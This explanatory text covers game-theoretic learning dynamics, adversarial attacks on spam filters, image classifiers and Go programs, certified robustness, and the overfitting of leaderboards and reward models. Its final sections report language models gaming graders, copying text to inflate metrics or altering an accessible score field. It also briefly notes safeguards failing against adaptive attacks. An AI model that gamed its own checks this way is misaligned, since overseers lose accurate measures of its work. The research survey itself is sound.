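Fictitious play is an *uncoupled* rule, which means that a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's play and on the player's own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to converge to equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium. Their proof assumes that the rule works in continuous time, responds smoothly to the current strategies, keeps no other memory and involves no randomness. It also assumes that the equilibrium must robustly attract nearby play, but it doesn't assume that players try to improve their payoffs.

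One version of the proof uses a game by James Jordan, in which three players sit in a circle. Each has two actions and wants to choose differently from the next player.

1. In the only equilibrium, each player uses each action half the time.
2. Change player 3's payoffs slightly, so that player 3 is indifferent when player 1 uses its first action 52 percent of the time. In the new equilibrium player 1 is at 52 percent and the others stay at 50. A rule that converges in this game must leave player 1 at rest there.
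3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games. An uncoupled rule therefore leaves player 1 at rest at 52 percent in the original game too, although that is no longer the equilibrium. The same is true of any other probability close to one half.
4. By symmetry, no player corrects its own small deviations. To a first approximation, play then preserves volume, as the scores do under continuous Hedge, so it can't close in on the equilibrium.

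This doesn't contradict the convergence results for zero-sum games, because a player who knows that a game is zero-sum can work out the opponent's payoffs from its own.

Later work relaxed the other assumptions. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) lets players store extra quantities, such as a forecast of where payoffs are heading, much as optimistic methods do. For any game with an isolated equilibrium in which every player uses every action, some rule of this kind converges from nearby starting points, but every such rule fails in some other game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2025) constructs pairs of games in which any rule that learns the mixed equilibrium of one can't learn that of the other. Someone therefore has to choose a rule to suit the game, which requires knowledge that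 the players are supposed to lack.

Random search avoids this problem. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, gave a rule that finds a *pure* equilibrium, one in which nobody randomizes, in every game that has one:

1. If all players repeated their actions in the last two rounds, and yours was a best response, play it again.
2. Otherwise, choose an action at random.

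Under a rule with two rounds of memory, players who reach a pure equilibrium twice in a row keep playing it forever. Any other repeated combination leaves at least one player dissatisfied, who then starts searching again. The rule needs both rounds because no player can recognize an equilibrium alone, so all the players use a repeated combination as the signal to check whether they are satisfied. In games with only mixed equilibria, a similar search with a longer memory gets as close to equilibrium as the designer likes.

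The search is slow, however. If 10 players have two actions each and only one of the 1,024 combinations is an equilibrium, they have to play it by chance twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds. With 20 players, it takes about a trillion. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) notes that every known uncoupled rule that converges to approximate equilibria relies on exhaustive search of this kind.

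### A game that defeats every continuous rule

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that there is a game in which every learning rule fails if it is continuous, doesn't randomize and depends only on the current strategies. This holds even if the players know all the payoffs and can coordinate their adjustments. The game has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of strategies.

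Suppose the rim of a flat disc represents the equilibria, and a rule carries every point of the disc to the rim while keeping points that start near the rim near it. Points close to the left edge must end up on the left, and points close to the right edge on the right. Somewhere in between, the rule would have to tear the disc, which a continuous rule can't do, so some points never reach the rim. Like the disc, the space of strategies has no hole, but the loop of equilibria surrounds one. Milionis and colleagues make this precise with the *Conley index*, an algebraic description of the shape of the set that attracts play. If this set and the whole space have different indices, play from some starting points must never reach the set.

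*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out two limits of the theorem. One is that the game is *degenerate*, meaning that some of its payoffs tie by coincidence. At one equilibrium, for example, both players use their first action, but each would do equally well with the third. Almost all games lack such ties, and a small random change to the payoffs would break the loop into separate equilibria.

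The other limit is the strict definition of convergence. It treats the loop as a single destination and requires that play not leave it after a tiny disturbance. Without this requirement, a rule could carry play from anywhere in the disc to one point on the left of the rim. Play would always end at an equilibrium, but from just inside the right edge it would first have to move away from the rim and cross the disc.

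Milionis and colleagues partly answer the objection about ties. They prove that the same obstacle exists for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy, and that this result also covers nearby games without ties. They calculate that the allowed gain can be as high as 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. But here too the definition is strict. It requires that play be able to stay at every approximate equilibrium, so a rule that led play from every starting point to one exact equilibrium would count as a failure.

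### Going straight to an equilibrium

For games without ties, Milionis and colleagues give a simple rule that always converges, in which play moves in a straight line from its current position towards one chosen equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues use this rule to show that the real obstacle is computation. The rule works in every game if convergence means only that play ends at an equilibrium from every starting point, but it is a poor model of learning because someone has to find the equilibrium first.

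Even a single step of this rule is provably as hard to compute as the equilibrium itself. Suppose a program could quickly calculate the next step from any point. The equilibrium must lie on the line through that point in the direction of the step. One number describes the position along this line, and in a two-player game the equilibrium conditions become quadratic inequalities in that number, which a computer can solve quickly to find the equilibrium. But finding an equilibrium of a general game is PPAD-hard, so a fast way to compute the step would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, which researchers consider unlikely.

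Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if any rule that always converges had steps that were easy to compute in all games, then equilibria would be easy to compute too. This doesn't follow from the known hardness results, because a rule with easy steps might need exponentially many of them. They prove a weaker version for rules that have an easily computed measure of progress, which improves at every step until play reaches equilibrium. Such a rule with easy steps would make PPAD equal to a smaller class called CLS, which is also unlikely.

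The general conjecture remains open, and Biggar and colleagues explain why the usual kind of proof probably won't settle it. Such a proof would assume that a convergent rule exists, query it at a number of points, and use the answers to find an equilibrium. They show that a rule can give the same answers as a standard rule at those points and still converge because it behaves differently everywhere else. The queries would then provide only what anyone could already compute from the standard rule.

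### Correlated equilibria and traffic lights

Learning can reach a weaker kind of equilibrium than Nash equilibrium. Suppose two drivers arrive at a crossing, and each can go or stop. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and if both go, each gets −9. In one Nash equilibrium the first driver always goes and the second always stops, and in another the roles are reversed. In the only fair one, each driver goes 10 percent of the time, so both average 0 and they crash in 1 percent of encounters.

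A traffic light that gives each driver green half the time raises both averages to 0.5 and prevents crashes. Neither driver wants to disobey it, because a green light means the other driver will stop and a red light means the other will go. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a random draw recommends an action to each player and nobody can gain by doing something else after seeing their recommendation. In a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to follow the recommendation before seeing it, and nobody can gain by committing to a fixed action instead.

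If all players have low regret, their shared history can coordinate them as a traffic light does. A mediator could pick a past round at random and recommend that each player repeat their action from that round. A player's regret per round is what they would gain on average by committing to the best fixed action instead, so if every player's regret per round goes to zero, the history approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. To approach correlated equilibria, players need the stronger property of low *swap regret*, which means they would have gained little by replacing every use of one action with another.

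Uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell cite several, including one by Foster and Vohra in which players best-respond to calibrated forecasts of each other. They suggest a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule must involve some coordination. In Shapley's game, choosing at random among the six pairs of actions in the cycle is a correlated equilibrium that gives each player an average payoff of 0.5.

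The coarse version can include actions that no sensible player would use. Suppose two friends choose between two cafés each day. Meeting is worth 10 to each, missing each other is worth 0, and each can walk directly or take a detour that lowers their payoff by 1. If they alternate between the cafés together and always take the detour, each gets 9 a day. Going directly to the same café every day would average only 5, because the friend is there half the time, so neither has any regret. Yet the direct route is better by 1 whatever the other does. Low swap regret rules this out. Hedge also avoids it in practice, because the direct route outscores the detour every day and the detour's share of the weight shrinks exponentially.

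As in zero-sum games, current play can keep moving while the history approaches these equilibria.

### Games in which simple rules converge

Equilibrium is easier to reach in some classes of games. Hart and Mas-Colell list two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games and *dominance-solvable* games, in which repeatedly removing inferior actions leaves a single outcome. Potential games have a potential function, as the game between publishers does under a linear ranking rule.

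Potential games are rare, but play can converge in other games too. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, studied games without ties that have a pure equilibrium. When there are many players compared with the number of actions each has, nearly all such games have a chain of best responses from any starting point to every pure equilibrium. The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as players are added. Play then reaches a pure equilibrium under a simple uncoupled rule in which every player, in each round, randomly either switches to a best response or repeats their last action. These games can still contain cycles, but play eventually leaves them by chance.

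The result counts every ordering of preferences equally, but real games are not random in this way. It also gives no bound on how long convergence takes, and it fails when the number of players is fixed and the number of actions available to each player grows.

### Self-play and populations of opponents

In *self-play*, a program practises against its own latest version. In games that resemble rock-paper-scissors, the program can end up repeating the same cycle of strategies. Many strategy games are like this: an early attack beats a player who invests in growth, a strong defence beats the early attack, and growth beats a player who overspends on defence. If each version learns to beat only the one before it, a program that starts with rock switches to paper, then scissors, then rock again. The fourth version is no better than the first, even though every version wins all its games against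 its predecessor and the training results look excellent.

A remedy is to keep the old versions and train against all of them. Training against their average is fictitious play, which converges in two-player zero-sum games if each new version is a true best response. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, used a more elaborate form of this in 2019. Its *league* had three kinds of program:

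- Main agents practised against themselves and against past members of the league, and met the opponents that beat them more often.
- Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, which exposed their weaknesses.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that the whole league had failed to counter.

AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of the human players on the game's official ladder. This shows that the league produced a strong player, but not that it came close to equilibrium. Measuring that would require a perfect opponent, which nobody can compute for a game of that size.

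*Policy-space response oracles*, a method from 2017, calculates the mix of past opponents to train against. It finds an equilibrium among the strategies on its list, trains a best response to that equilibrium, adds the response to the list and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if the list has only rock, the best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the new list is to always play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three on the list, the equilibrium is an even mix, and no new strategy can beat it. In larger games the list may have to grow very long, and each addition requires a full training run.

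More recent work suggests that a population is often unnecessary. DeepMind's DeepNash, which reached expert level at the board game Stratego in 2022, used self-play with a penalty for moving too far from a reference strategy, which the developers updated from time to time. The penalty shrinks the cycles. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph et al., 2025) compared the approaches over thousands of training runs. Methods based on fictitious play or on growing lists of strategies did not outperform ordinary self-play with a reward for keeping choices varied. The paper measured how much a perfect opponent could win against each program. This is possible only in games far smaller than StarCraft, so the comparison doesn't settle whether AlphaStar needed its league.

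## Attackers who adapt to a defence

Unlike most borrowers and publishers, spammers gain mainly when a filter makes mistakes. The defender also has to release the filter first, so an attacker can study it for weak points. A defence that stops every known attack may therefore fail as soon as someone designs an attack against it.

### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues started from a common spam filter, naive Bayes, which gives each word a score. Words more common in spam score above zero, words more common in legitimate mail score below zero, and the filter blocks any message whose total exceeds a threshold. A spammer who knows the scores can lower a message's total by adding words with negative scores. If a message is 6 points over the threshold, adding three words that score −2.5 each gets it through.

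For each message it receives, their improved filter computes which spam messages a spammer would have disguised as this one, and adds the probabilities of those messages to the probability that the message is spam. A message that barely passes because of a few innocent words therefore counts as suspicious. They tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer could add or replace up to 20 words per message.

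| Spammer's tactic | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The improved filter did this without blocking more legitimate mail. But the test was easy, because the spammer always chose the easiest disguise that would fool the ordinary filter, which is exactly what the improved filter's design assumed. When both sides kept adapting to each other, the filter's performance alternated between two levels and never settled. Spammers added the most innocent words, which made those words common in spam, so the next filter no longer treated them as innocent. Spammers then stopped using the words, and they became useful again.

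In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) model spam filtering as a game in which the designer commits to a filter first, anticipating how senders will respond. Senders want low spam scores but lose something by changing their messages. In the simplest version, every sender lowers the score by the same amount, κ. Training allows for this by requiring spam to score at least 1 + κ above the boundary, while legitimate mail needs to be only 1 − κ below it.

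They trained filters on the oldest 400 messages in each of four email collections, then tested them on later mail in 20 successive batches per collection. Their best filter did significantly better than a standard support vector machine in 69 of the 80 batches and significantly worse in 6. It did significantly better than logistic regression in 57 batches and significantly worse in 5. The advantage was slight in a collection that covered only about three months, and it shrank when the filters had more training data.

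A version designed for a sender who only wanted to raise the filter's loss did worse than the best filter in 48 batches and better in 9. It still beat the ordinary filters more often than it lost to them, but it guarded against changes that would not have helped a spammer sell anything. A filter designed for both sides to move at once did almost as well as the best one, so committing first mattered less than having a realistic model of the sender. The later mail was real, but its senders were not responding to these particular filters. The experiment therefore tested how well each filter worked as spam changed in general, not how well it worked against a spammer who had studied it.

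### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In images, the change can be too small for people to notice. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8.

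Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a simple classifier rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. If every value changes by 8, up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.017. If each change instead has the same sign as its weight, the total moves by 0.96, 55 times as much.

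*Adversarial training* prepares a classifier for the worst change in a chosen set Δ, such as all changes of up to 8 per colour value. It looks for the model θ that solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ; x + δ, y) ],

where x is an image and y its correct label. Training alternates between two steps:

1. For each image in a batch, search for the change δ that raises the current model's loss the most. This is the inner maximization.
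2. Adjust the model to lower its loss on the altered images.

Brückner and Scheffer's worst-case filter has the same form, with a limited region around each email in place of Δ. Training can cycle, as in other min-max problems.

If the inner maximization is exact and the worst loss is low, no attack within Δ can succeed on those images. But the guarantee does not cover changes outside Δ. With the simple classifier above, an image whose total is 1 above the boundary keeps its label under every change of up to 8 per colour value, but a change of 9 can move the total by 1.08 and flip the answer. A guarantee for limited colour changes also does not cover rotations of the picture.

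Another problem is that nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a large network. The search usually follows the slope of the loss and stops at the worst change it finds, but a better search might find a worse one. A network can therefore do well in training because it makes the search miss harmful changes within Δ.

### Testing defences with new attacks

Many published defences had this weakness. For example, a defence might round the colour values before classifying an image. Tiny changes then usually have no effect on the output, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the attacker's search. The attacker can recover a useful slope by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on hiding the slope in some way. They broke six of the seven completely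 and the other partly.

Researchers then began to test their defences with *adaptive* attacks, which take the defence into account. It is hard to test one's own defence well this way. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried to do so.

The leaderboard RobustBench now tests defences with a standard set of four attacks and records a lower score if a more specialized attack produces one. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network correctly classifies 94.78 percent of unaltered images and none under attack. Under attack, an adversarially trained network from 2018 classifies 44.04 percent correctly, and the best one listed, from 2024, classifies 73.71 percent correctly. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 2 percent under attack.

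Testing with the standard attacks can still overstate robustness. One 2024 entry scores 75.28 percent against them, which would put it first, but a specialized attack lowers its score to 73.10 percent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still reports the higher figure and calls that model the most robust.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the leaderboard's 98 robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 12 points below the best ordinary model, which gets 99.5 percent right. Part of that gap comes from the robust models' older or weaker network designs. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, they lost an average of 7.6 points. The best robust model classifies 93.68 percent of unaltered images correctly, but an attacker can still change about a fifth of all its answers from right to wrong.

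### A flaw in a superhuman Go program

Go should favour the defender, because the attacker can only make legal moves and a program that learns by playing against itself already trains against an opponent trying to beat it. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any human when it searches enough positions before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacking program could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights. Its first attack exploited the scoring rules for computer Go. It left a few stones in territory that KataGo treated as its own, KataGo passed as if it had won, and the game ended with that territory worth nothing. This worked in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not search ahead. A simple rule against passing too early stopped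 it completely.

The researchers then repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a more serious flaw. The new attacker led KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 95.7 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. Against the version without the passing rule, it won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

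The attacker played Go badly and lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from its games and used it to win over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The trick also worked, though much less often, against two other superhuman programs that the attacker had never practised on.

### Repairs and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that searched just 32 positions per move. But after more training against the new version, the attacker won 47 percent of games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

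Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two further repairs. First, they alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, training the program to beat each new attacker. Second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how their new attackers did.

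| Repaired program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricking it into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
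| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer result shows that KataGo's type of network is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because the program's only opponent shares its blind spots and is unlikely to expose them. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did, but did not test this.

Some evidence suggests that repairs make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4 percent of games when the program searched 4,096 positions, whereas the original ring attack worked even against searches of millions of positions. Wang and colleagues also found that their attacker needed more computing power for each gain in its win rate against the repaired KataGo than against the original. Defending against any one known attack also takes relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment,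 finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to resist them.

The repairs to KataGo show no clear sign of ending. According to *Beyond the Board*, the ring attack won only 27 percent of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The developer then added examples of that attack and of the two-stone trick to KataGo's training, yet a new attacker won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version at the same search level. The repair did not remove the flaw, though the higher win rate does not mean that it made KataGo weaker, because the two attackers were trained differently.

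Nearly all the attacks in the table use rings, which human players can easily learn to handle. The programs seem to have learned to recognize particular rings without learning the general idea, so a ring of a different size or with different stones inside could still beat them. In principle the repairs could end, because Go is a finite zero-sum game and so has a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough variety of attacks might remove the flaw. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while under attack, since in all these tests the attacker could practise against a program that never changed.

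*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Adversarial training cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 percent, but a newly trained attacker found a different weak point. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that safeguards on language models also do much worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones.

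### Guarantees against any small change

A defender who can prove that no sufficiently small change to the input will alter the classifier's answer does not need to predict the attacker's method. *Randomized smoothing* makes such a proof possible by adding random noise to the input. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee for this method, meaning that no stronger one is possible without knowing more about the classifier.

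Take any classifier f and an image x. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and let the smoothed classifier answer with the class that f gives most often. If f gives that class with probability p, greater than one half, then the answer stays the same for every change to x shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then R is 0.64, because Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The proof involves finding the classifier that would be easiest to attack.

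1. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The attacker wants as many copies as possible to leave the region where f gives the original class.
2. That region contains 90 percent of the original cloud. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, the region of this size that loses the most copies has a flat boundary at a right angle to the move.
3. For a flat boundary to have 90 percent of the cloud on one side, it must lie 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre. After the move, the original class has probability Φ(1.28 − r/0.5), which stays above one half as long as r is below 0.64.

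The original class does at least as well for any other classifier with the same p. The guarantee therefore holds regardless of how the attacker finds the change or how much computing power they have.

However, the defender cannot calculate p exactly and has to estimate it by running the classifier on many noisy copies, so the guarantee is probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes. Suppose the defender accepts a 0.1 percent chance of error and all the copies get the same class. With 100 copies, the defender can be confident only that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. With 10,000 copies, the radius is 1.6, so a hundred times as much computation roughly doubles it.

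More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides details that the classifier needs. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct and provably stable within a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of images. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison classified 91 percent of unaltered images correctly.

A radius of 0.5 is also small for images of this size. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by a third of a step on the scale from 0 to 255. RobustBench's ImageNet test allows every value to change by up to 4 steps. *Smoothing* with equal noise in all directions can guarantee safety only within a fixed distance, although *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants for regions of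 other shapes. For spam, a short distance in word counts is a poor measure of what a sender can change, since they can rewrite the whole message.

Other methods can prove guarantees for the larger changes in the CIFAR-10 test. RobustBench lists a network that is provably correct for 32.24 percent of images under any change of up to 8 per colour value. The standard attacks leave it correct on 32.64 percent, so even a perfect attacker could lower that score by at most another 0.4 points. But the network classifies only 44.73 percent of unaltered images correctly.

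## AI models trained and ranked by a score

Developers rank AI models by their scores on shared tests and train them to score well with automated graders. A test or grader can become less accurate without changing, because developers and models adapt to its errors.

### How a leaderboard leaks answers

In a typical machine learning competition, the organizer publishes the test cases without their answers, and teams submit their predictions. A public leaderboard shows each team's accuracy on part of the test, and the organizer uses the rest for the final ranking. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to climb such a leaderboard without looking at the cases. Suppose there are 12,000 yes-or-no cases, of which 4,000 count towards the public score.

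1. Submit 1,000 lists of random guesses. Each scores about 50 percent, give or take 0.8 points.
2. Keep the lists that scored above 50 percent. By luck, they match an average of 50.6 percent of the public answers.
3. For each case, submit the answer that most of these lists give.

Each list is only slightly better than chance on the public cases, but a vote among 500 of them is much better. The table gives the expected accuracy of the final list.

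| Random lists submitted | Accuracy on the 4,000 public cases | Accuracy on the other 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 50% |

The team doesn't need to know which cases are public, because the vote has no effect on average accuracy for the others.

The guarantee for a fixed source covers many models at once, but only if they are fixed before any of their scores are seen. If a team fixed 1,000 lists in advance, there would be at least a 95 percent chance that every list's public score was within 3.6 points of its true accuracy. The final list here depends on earlier scores, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, and its public score is 11 points too high. With k submissions and n public cases, the possible error grows as √(k/n) under this attack, compared with √((log k)/n) for lists fixed in advance.

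### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the team sees its previous best again. Blum and Hardt prove that this works by counting everything a team could learn from the scores it is shown.

1. With a margin of 5 points, a team's displayed score can improve only about 20 times, however many lists it submits.
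2. The team's feedback therefore consists of the times of those improvements and the scores shown. The number of possible histories grows only as a power of k, whereas with full feedback it can grow exponentially.
3. The team's strategy turns each history into one next submission. All the lists it could ever submit therefore form a fixed collection, and the ordinary guarantee applies to that collection.

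For k submissions and n public test cases, the error is then at most about (log k/n)^(1/3), while no method can guarantee an error below about √(log k/n). The upper bound is loose for small tests, allowing an error of more than 20 points with 1,000 submissions and 4,000 public cases.

The Ladder did much better than this in simulations of the attack, where its error was no larger than the amount by which the best random list beat chance. Even without a margin, only about seven of 1,000 random lists should set a new record, so the team has few useful lists to combine. The simulations used a version that sets the margin automatically, based on how much the errors of two submissions differ.

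The Ladder also hides real improvements when they are small, and it is weaker if one team can open many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts the team has.

### Reused tests in practice

Most teams aren't trying to extract the answers. Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recompute the leaderboards of a contest on the competition site Kaggle, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. Among the top ten places, it only swapped two in the final ranking and reordered three in the public one. There was little overfitting in the contest, and the leading entries tended to do slightly worse on the public cases than on the private ones. Blum and Hardt suggest that teams who use the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats their last one are in effect running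 the Ladder themselves.

Image benchmarks gave similar evidence after years of heavier reuse. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The drop probably came from somewhat harder images rather than overfitting, because the models kept nearly the same order and each point gained on the old test came with more than a point on the new one. If developers had been fitting the old test, the newest models should have lost the most.

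Language models have another way to overfit, because their training text may contain the test questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly 1,200 new problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate the old questions word for word. The leading models showed little sign of overfitting. A high score on an old benchmark can therefore overstate a particular model's ability even if the benchmark still ranks most models correctly.

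### Chatbot Arena

A leaderboard can use human judgments instead of fixed answers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that Chatbot Arena users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. The site converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players, so a model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64 percent of their comparisons. There is no answer key to leak, but developers can still fit their models to the topics and formats popular on the site.

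*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) showed that the site let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries, and Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. In simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Singh and colleagues submitted several versions of their own models and found that a developer could gain from testing multiple versions even when they were identical or nearly so.

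Luck alone would rarely produce a gain of 100 points. If ten versions of a model were identical and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 15 points too high on average. A gain that large requires either scores based on few votes or real differences in how much voters like the versions.

The site's operators replied that they had treated developers fairly, since developers decide how many versions to submit, and that votes cast after a model's release correct a lucky score. The second point is a good answer to the problem of luck, but it doesn't help if a developer picks the version that best suits the voters and then releases a different one. In April 2025 Meta took second place with a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, but the version it released to the public ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

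### Why training finds a grader's mistakes

Training can exploit a score much more thoroughly than developers can. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model, called the *policy*, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is accurate mainly on answers like those that people compared, but training moves the policy towards different ones.

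Suppose 90 percent of a policy's answers are ordinary and worth 5, and 9.9 percent are good and worth 8. The grader scores all of these correctly. The remaining 0.1 percent are worthless but contain a trick that makes the grader give them 10. On a random sample, the grader is wrong about one answer in a thousand. Now let the policy write n answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n sampling*.

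| Answers to choose from | Average grader score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.3 | 2.9 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of a few answers usually gives a good one, because good answers are much more common than tricks that exploit the score. When there are many answers to choose from, a trick is more likely to be among them, and it will be chosen because it scores higher. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, since it makes high-scoring answers more likely.

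This decline in true value is called *over-optimization*. It is expensive to measure with people, who would have to label a large number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues therefore let a "gold-standard" reward model take the place of people. They used its judgments to train other reward models, optimized policies against those, and checked the results with the gold model. Over-optimization occurred with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the formula

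R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the original one. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it.

The formula implies that the true reward peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level when log d = α/β. With natural logarithms, the second distance is e, or about 2.7, times the first. A developer who trains to 2.7 times the best distance loses the whole gain, even though the reward model's score may have risen throughout.

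*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger reward models and more data reduce overoptimization, and proposes combining several reward models so that a trick must work on more than one of them. It is less clear how much data would be enough. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

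Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the policy directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality and found that the same formula fits these methods' results well. In that study, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

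Over-optimization is harder to notice when performance doesn't fall. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as copying text to raise an automatic metric or altering a score field they could access. In some cases, the ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common.

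### Retraining the grader

The obvious repair is to have people label the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model on them. In the example, the grader would learn to give the trick a score of 0. If the next trick occurs in only one answer in 10,000, choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers gives an average true value of 7.2 instead of 2.9, but choosing the highest-scoring of 10,000 lowers it to 2.9 again. Each repair lets the developer optimize harder before the true value starts to fall.

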